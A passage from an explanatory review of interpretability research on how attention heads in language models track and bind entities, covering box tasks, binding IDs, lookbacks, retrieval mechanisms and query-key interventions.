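| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% |

Training on arithmetic improved the models' performance on a task about boxes, and the original circuit accounts for almost 90% of the improved models' accuracy. When the team searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found the same four groups of heads, but with 175 heads instead of 72. They describe the new circuits as roughly supersets of the original. Each contains 54 of the original 72 heads, including all five structure readers but only 27 of the 40 value fetchers.

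Goat's larger circuit also works in Llama-7B, where it reaches 77%, compared with 66% for the full model. The experiment only replaced the outputs of the other heads with averages, so some of those heads must normally lower performance. The team suspects that these are negative heads like those in GPT-2 small. The experiment did not change the circuit's weights, so Llama-7B already has much of the ability that appears after fine-tuning.

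To locate the improvement, Prakash and colleagues ran Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt and copied the outputs of selected heads from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. Copying the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. This result can't show which step improved, because those outputs include the effects of every earlier step.

Copying only the position transmitters' outputs gave a smaller but still substantial gain. This result is more informative about the query link because Llama-7B's own value fetchers had to read the copied signal. They could do so without fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned signal led them to the right object more often. Some of the gain may come from additional heads, since 15 position transmitters carry the object's position in Goat's circuit, compared with five in Llama-7B's. When the team tested the original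 five in Goat, those heads performed about as well as they did in Llama-7B.

### The four groups in other models

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same four groups in CodeLlama-13B and Gemma-2-2B and also describes the last link as query composition. However, its path patching is weak evidence for a position signal because, in the paper's example, the new prompt replaces the objects but keeps every label, place and question. The search would therefore tend to miss a head that carries only a place.

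A separate experiment provides better evidence. The team shuffled the list, replaced its objects and copied the vector at the last token from the shuffled prompt into the original run. When the vector was copied in the middle layers, the model often named the object whose position in the original list matched the correct answer's position in the shuffled list. This shows that the vector encodes a position, but it doesn't identify the heads that wrote it, because the vector contains the output of every earlier component.

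Tang and colleagues also added instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1". In CodeLlama-13B, the heads that process objects from these instructions mostly differ from the heads that process the original list, except in the two groups at the last token. The directions that encode a listed object's position worked about as well for objects added by an instruction. So different heads can supply the same kind of signal to the value fetchers.

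### Choosing the next argument in a docstring

Heads can also find an item in a list without information about its number. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) studied a small model trained on English and Python code. A docstring is a description inside a function that often lists the function's arguments in order. If a function takes the arguments "load", "size", "files" and "last", and the docstring has already described "load" and "size", the model should predict "files". It predicted the correct argument about 75% of the time.

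Heimersheim and Janiak considered three ways the model could choose the next argument. It could predict the argument that follows "size" in the function's definition. It could use the line number and predict the third argument on the third line. Or it could rule out the arguments that have already occurred twice, as in the IOI task. They were confident that the model uses the first two to some degree. To study the first on its own, they added arguments to the definition so that the other two methods would give wrong answers, and accuracy fell to 56%.

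On these prompts, two chains of heads meet at the end.

1. In the definition, heads 1.4 and 2.0 carry "size" forward to the position of "files", by way of the comma between them.
2. In the docstring, head 1.4 acts as an induction head. From the start of the new line, it attends to "size" on the previous line and brings that name to the last position.
3. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 attend from the last position to the arguments in the definition. They give "files" about twice as much attention as the others, and copy it.

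The query in the third step appears to contain "size", and the key at "files" appears to indicate that the previous argument was "size". The signal therefore identifies an argument by the one before it rather than by its number in the list. The line-number method would be closer to the signal in Llama-7B, but Heimersheim and Janiak did not trace that method.

Their evidence for the query link is also less direct, because they patched the outputs of whole heads and inferred the types of composition from how the heads behaved. As in Llama-7B, what head 1.4 writes at the last position cannot change the keys in the definition, which comes earlier in the text. They estimate that their circuit recovers at most half of the model's performance, so other heads probably contribute to the choice.

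### Where to look and where not to look

The chain in Llama-7B closely resembles the one for IOI. In both, heads respond to a repeated token, other heads carry the result to the last token, and copying heads receive it in their queries. But the repeated "John" in IOI is the wrong answer, so the S-inhibition signal steers the copying heads away from it, whereas the repeated "Y" belongs to the right answer, and the position transmitters' signal steers the copying heads toward that answer.

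With only two candidates, lowering the wrong one's score has nearly the same effect as raising the right one's. With more candidates, the effects can differ. In the docstring task, ruling out "load" and "size" would still leave "files" and "last", so the model would also need a way to favor the earlier of the two. A signal that points to "files" does not need this extra rule, but it has to distinguish more positions than the two in an IOI prompt.

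The box task can also require a model to avoid an answer, and CodeLlama-13B seems to do this without a signal for which position to avoid. After an instruction such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", Tang and colleagues found a removal mark on the word "jar" itself. Erasing the mark there made the model predict the jar again, but erasing it at the box label did not, so the mark applies to the jar in any box. When told "Remove the hat from Box 0" while the hat was in Box 3, the model wrongly left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of cases. The team could not find the heads that read the mark, so it is unclear whether the mark changes where later heads attend.

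## Pointers to bound entities in larger models

When Llama-7B does the box task, the position transmitters write an object's position into the value fetchers' queries. This can only work if the keys at the object tokens already carry some marker of position. Research on larger models has focused on these markers and how a copy of one reaches the last token. The general problem, called binding, is to represent which attribute belongs to which entity.

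### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA-30B short texts saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They propose that the model marks each pair with an abstract binding ID. The vectors at "Alice" and "France" share one ID, and the vectors at "Bob" and "Thailand" share another. To answer a question about Alice, the model finds the country whose ID matches hers.

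They tested this by replacing the vectors at a single token, at every layer, while keeping the text's other vectors fixed. When they replaced the vectors at "France" with those of a different country from another text, the model placed Alice in that country's capital and still answered correctly about Bob. They then altered the position information so that the two names' vectors acted as if they had swapped places. The answers hardly changed, so the model does not pair names with countries by token position when it reads the question. The IDs may still reflect order, because the model could assign them in order as it reads the text and then keep them in the vectors.

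If an ID is a vector that the model adds to the word's own vector, then the vector at country $a$ in pair $k$ is

$$\Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $f_A(a)$ represents the country and $b_A(k)$ the ID. The same holds for names, with different vectors. Feng and Steinhardt estimated $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$ by averaging over 500 texts. Adding this difference at the first country and subtracting it at the second exchanges the two IDs and leaves the countries alone.

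| IDs exchanged | Accuracy, first name | Accuracy, second name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| the countries' | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| the names' | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of IDs makes the model give the other person's city. Swapping both sets restores the right answers, which is the best evidence that the model matches IDs. Random vectors of the same length have almost no effect.

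The IDs also transfer between tasks. On texts with three pairs, IDs estimated from a task about colored shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for the task's own IDs and 33% for guessing. But Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task where the model binds in another way, so the IDs are not universal. They did not look for the heads involved. They speculate that some heads compare IDs, which would put one ID in a query and the other in a key.

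### Lookbacks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), some of whom had earlier studied the boxes, traced such marks from a story to the answer in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In their stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither knows what the other has done. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown". On these stories, Llama-3-70B-Instruct was right 95% of the time, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 96% and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct 88%.

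The marks here are ordering IDs, which record whether a token is the first or second character, object or drink. In a lookback, the model makes two copies of an ordering ID. One copy, the address, stays at an earlier token beside the payload, which is information the model will need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the token where the model needs the payload. There the pointer enters a head's query and matches the address in the earlier token's key, so the head attends to the earlier token and brings back the payload.

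If the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the proposed steps are as follows.

1. "Carla" and "cup" receive the marks "second character" and "second object".
2. Heads copy both marks to "coffee" as an address. The payload beside it is the mark "second drink".
3. The same two marks reach the question's "Carla" and "cup", and heads carry them from there to the last token as pointers.
4. The pointers match the address at "coffee", and the last token receives "second drink".
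5. This mark now acts as a pointer in another lookback. It matches the mark at "coffee", and the payload this time is the word itself.

The team tested the last two steps with a second story in which Carla acts first and fills her cup with tea. They copied the vector at the last token of this story into the model's run on the original story. From layer 56 of the 70-billion-parameter model onwards, this changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases. Between layers 34 and 52, it changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied vector cannot have contained "beer", since the second story doesn't mention it, but a mark for "first drink" would pick out "beer" in the original story.

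In another experiment, on the address and payload, the team replaced the vector at each drink with the vector for the same drink from a version of the story with its two sentences reversed. Doing this in layers 33 to 38 made the model name the other drink, even though the words stayed the same and only their order marks changed.

The marks at the characters and objects appear earlier, in layers 20 to 34. Swapping them changed the answer only when the team held the vectors at the drinks fixed. Otherwise, the swap changed both the address and the pointer, so they still matched. This strongly suggests that the address and the pointer are copied from the same source.

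When the story also says that one character can see the other's actions, the team found signs of a further lookback, in which the sentence about seeing supplies the mark. Replacing that sentence's vectors changed the answer up to about layer 23, and replacing those of the question and the answer prompt changed it from layer 31 on. Between these layers, the answer changed only when both sets of vectors were replaced, as expected if the pointer and address have to match. The team could not establish what the payload is, though it may be the mark of the observed character.

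Prakash and colleagues found the same pattern in all three models. They patched whole vectors in every model, but patched smaller subspaces, selected by training a mask, only in the 70-billion-parameter one. None of these experiments changes a head's query on its own or identifies the heads that write the pointer. The team also compared the pointer's subspace with the query weights of every head. Heads in later layers read it most strongly by this measure, which, like a composition score, shows only what the heads could read.

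As with the boxes, the change at the last token probably acts through the query. Because "beer" comes earlier in the text, a change at the last token can redirect attention to it only by changing the query there. The experiment doesn't rule out that heads copy both drinks to the last token and an MLP selects one.

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes marks of this kind as a common finding, with ordering information forming at the entities' tokens in intermediate layers and later moving to the last token. But most of the clearest results come from texts with only two or three items.

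### Retrieval by place, by name and by direct pointer

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 groups. They distinguish three retrieval mechanisms. The positional mechanism uses the group's place in the list. The lexical mechanism uses the name in the question to find the word bound to it. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that comes from the answer's own token and points back to that token.

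The model needs the reflexive mechanism when the answer comes before the word that the question mentions, as with the boxes. In the text "Tim loves tea", the model can copy a reference to "Tim" forward to "tea". In the later question "Who loves tea?", the "tea" token retrieves this reference and passes it to the last token, where it matches "Tim".

To separate the three, the team copied the last token's vector between prompts, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. In the original prompt of their example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the other prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann.

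| What the copied vector supplies | Answer from the original list |
| --- | --- |
| the second place | jam |
| the name "Ann" | ale |
| a direct pointer to "pie" | pie |
| nothing that the model uses | tea |

The model could also have answered "pie" because the vector already contained the word. To check, the team repeated the test with a right answer that was not in the original list, such as "cod". Copying the vector before retrieval did not make the model output "cod", but copying it one layer later did. So before retrieval, the vector held a reference that needed a matching token in the text.

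With 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last groups. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the others came from groups close to the indicated place, so the signal had become imprecise. Classifiers trained to read a group's place from the residual stream also separated the ends of the list easily, but the vectors for middle places overlapped, increasingly so as the list grew. Padding shorter lists with filler text to the length of the longest changed little, so the number of groups matters more than the length of the text. The three steering directions in GPT-2 small's list task became crowded in a similar way at about nine or ten objects.

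An imprecise position in the query would raise the scores of several neighboring groups at once, whereas a name or direct pointer matches only one. In the middle of the list, the models relied mainly on the direct pointer when the answer came first in its group and on the name when it came last.

The team combined the three mechanisms in a simple model of the score for group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

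Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the place, the name and the direct pointer indicate. The first term is a bell curve around $i_P$, whose width depends on the place. Each other term adds to only one group. The team fitted the weights and the width to Gemma-2 2B's answers on a task with three words per group, then compared the predicted probabilities with Gemma's on combinations left out of the fit. A similarity of 1 means the two are identical.

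| Terms in the model | Answer first in group | Answer second | Answer third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| without place | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| without name | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| without direct pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| exact place only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full model averages 0.95. A model that always picks the exact place averages 0.44, which is worse than treating every group alike, because it puts all its probability on one place even when the signal is blurred. On two tasks in Qwen2.5-7B, the full model scores between 0.92 and 0.95.

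These scores describe averages over 150 interventions for each combination of places, so the fitted model may predict individual prompts less well. The interventions make the three signals disagree, whereas on an ordinary prompt they all indicate the same group. The team reports the fitted model only for Gemma-2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, so the evidence from all nine models covers only the general pattern.

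As in the lookback study, the main experiments replace the whole vector at the last token and do not identify individual heads. In a further test on Gemma-2 2B, stopping the last token from attending to the queried word in layers 11 to 16 lowered accuracy from 98% to 37%. Also blocking its attention to the token after that word lowered accuracy to 8%. Most of the information the last token needs for retrieval therefore passes through these two tokens.

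Long texts weaken some of the mechanisms more than others. As Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler between the groups, the name lost influence and the positional information became even less precise. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. They suggest that this may explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

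### Variables in programs

A model can also follow bindings by name through several steps. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on 17-line programs. Each line but the last sets a variable to a number or to the value of an earlier variable, and the last line asks for one variable's value. A shorter program might set b to 8, q to b and z to q, then ask for z. The answer can be up to four steps away, and the programs also contain other chains of variables as distractions.

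For the first 800 training steps, the model learned only to answer with a number, and it was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then rose to 56% as the model learned to give the number on the first line, or sometimes the second, where long chains tend to begin. Later it learned to follow the chains, and its final accuracy was above 99.9%. It still used the shortcut when the answer was on the first line, so the general method developed alongside the shortcut and overrode it when necessary.

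The team traced that method by changing the number at the start of the chain and patching the resulting activations into the original run. In the short program, the new value would appear at "8", then at "b" in the second line and at "q" in the third. Heads 6.5 and 7.7 move it through the first step, and heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 move it through the next steps. Heads 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 move it to the last token.

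These heads carry the value. The paired programs contained the same variables, so the search would miss a head that passed on only a variable's name. The experiment therefore can't identify heads that write a signal into another head's query.

A second experiment bears more directly on that question. The token on the right of each line carries both its value and the name of the variable on the left, so the vector at "8" also contains "b". This resembles a lookback, with the name as the address and the value as the payload. Wu and colleagues found 26 directions for names and 10 for numbers. Swapping the name directions between programs had the predicted effect 87% of the time, and swapping the number directions did so 92% of the time.

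A head at the later "b" could use this address without query composition, because the token's own embedding already encodes "b". The team did not change any queries, so this is an inference. The example still shows that a lookback need not begin with a head writing into another head's query. In the story about Carla, by contrast, the last token is a colon, so the information about her has to come from elsewhere.

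### Interventions on the queries themselves

Some of the latest studies still edit a token's whole vector. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) describes the last token's vector as the sum of one part for the text and another for where the fact being asked about comes in the order of mention. It steers with the average change that a question produces, which it calls the ordinal vector. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) swaps binding IDs at the token that names the entity in the question, which it calls the query position, so the edit affects the keys and values computed there as well as the queries.

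Oh and Demberg (2026) changed queries directly in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. In their prompts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. An instruction then swaps the contents of two boxes, and the model has to say what one box contains. If R and S swap contents, the answer for Box R is "sock". Patching suggests that the model keeps the original pairs and applies the swap when it answers, by using S's binding ID in place of R's.

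Path patching, run separately on the receiving heads' queries and values, gave a circuit of 38 of the 672 heads in Gemma-2 9B. With the other heads' outputs replaced by their averages, the circuit reached 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads. One group of heads in the circuit, the dereferencers, affects the queries of the heads that retrieve the answer.

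Copying only the dereferencers' attention weights from a prompt that required the first box's object raised the logit of "rabbit", the first object in the original prompt, by 6.79. When the other prompt had different objects but required the object in the same place, the logit of its own answer rose by only 0.26. The attention weights therefore select a place and carry over almost nothing about the other prompt's object.

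The team then averaged the dereferencers' query vectors over prompts that needed each ID. Adding the difference between two averages changes the ID in the query:

$$q \leftarrow q + \mu^Q(j) - \mu^Q(i)$$

They made the corresponding change to the keys of the boxes and objects, and then changed both sides together. If the head matches IDs, changing either side alone should move attention from pair $i$ to pair $j$, and the two changes together should cancel out. The table gives the average change in the log ratio of attention to $j$ over attention to $i$.

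| Model | Random change | Query | Keys | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2 9B | −0.28 | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | −0.10 | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

In Gemma-2 9B, changing the query multiplied the ratio by about 14 and raised the logit of $j$'s object by 4.25 relative to $i$'s. This is direct evidence that the dereferencers' own queries contain a binding ID. The claim that these heads steer the next group's queries rests on path patching. The same pattern is faint in Gemma-3 12B. In the Llama models, changing the query had no more effect than a random change, and the effects of changing both sides did not cancel out. Oh and Demberg conclude that these models rely more on the keys. They also note that their averages may miss IDs that a model represents nonlinearly or spreads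 over several subspaces.

Another study did find matching order information in Llama-3.1 8B. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, examined single heads that attend to the right box in a list of nine. They averaged the product of query and key over boxes whose place matched the question, and subtracted the average over boxes whose place did not:

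$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}]$$

Singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the directions in which queries and keys match on position. Two or three directions were usually enough, while a similar comparison for the queried word gave nine or ten.

The team tested these directions by swapping the relevant part of the correct box's key with that of another box. Swapping either the place or the word moved some of the head's attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping along random directions had almost no effect. The team did not change the queries, but only split them into parts to measure how much each part contributes to the attention score. However, swapping keys along the place and word directions can consistently draw attention away from the correct box only if the query favors that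 box's place. Since the correct place varies between prompts, the query must vary with it.

Lee and colleagues chose heads that already attended to the right box, on a task with no swap, so they may have studied different heads from the dereferencers. The weak query results for Llama-3.1 8B cover only one group of heads and one way of estimating the ID, so the model's queries may still contain such information.
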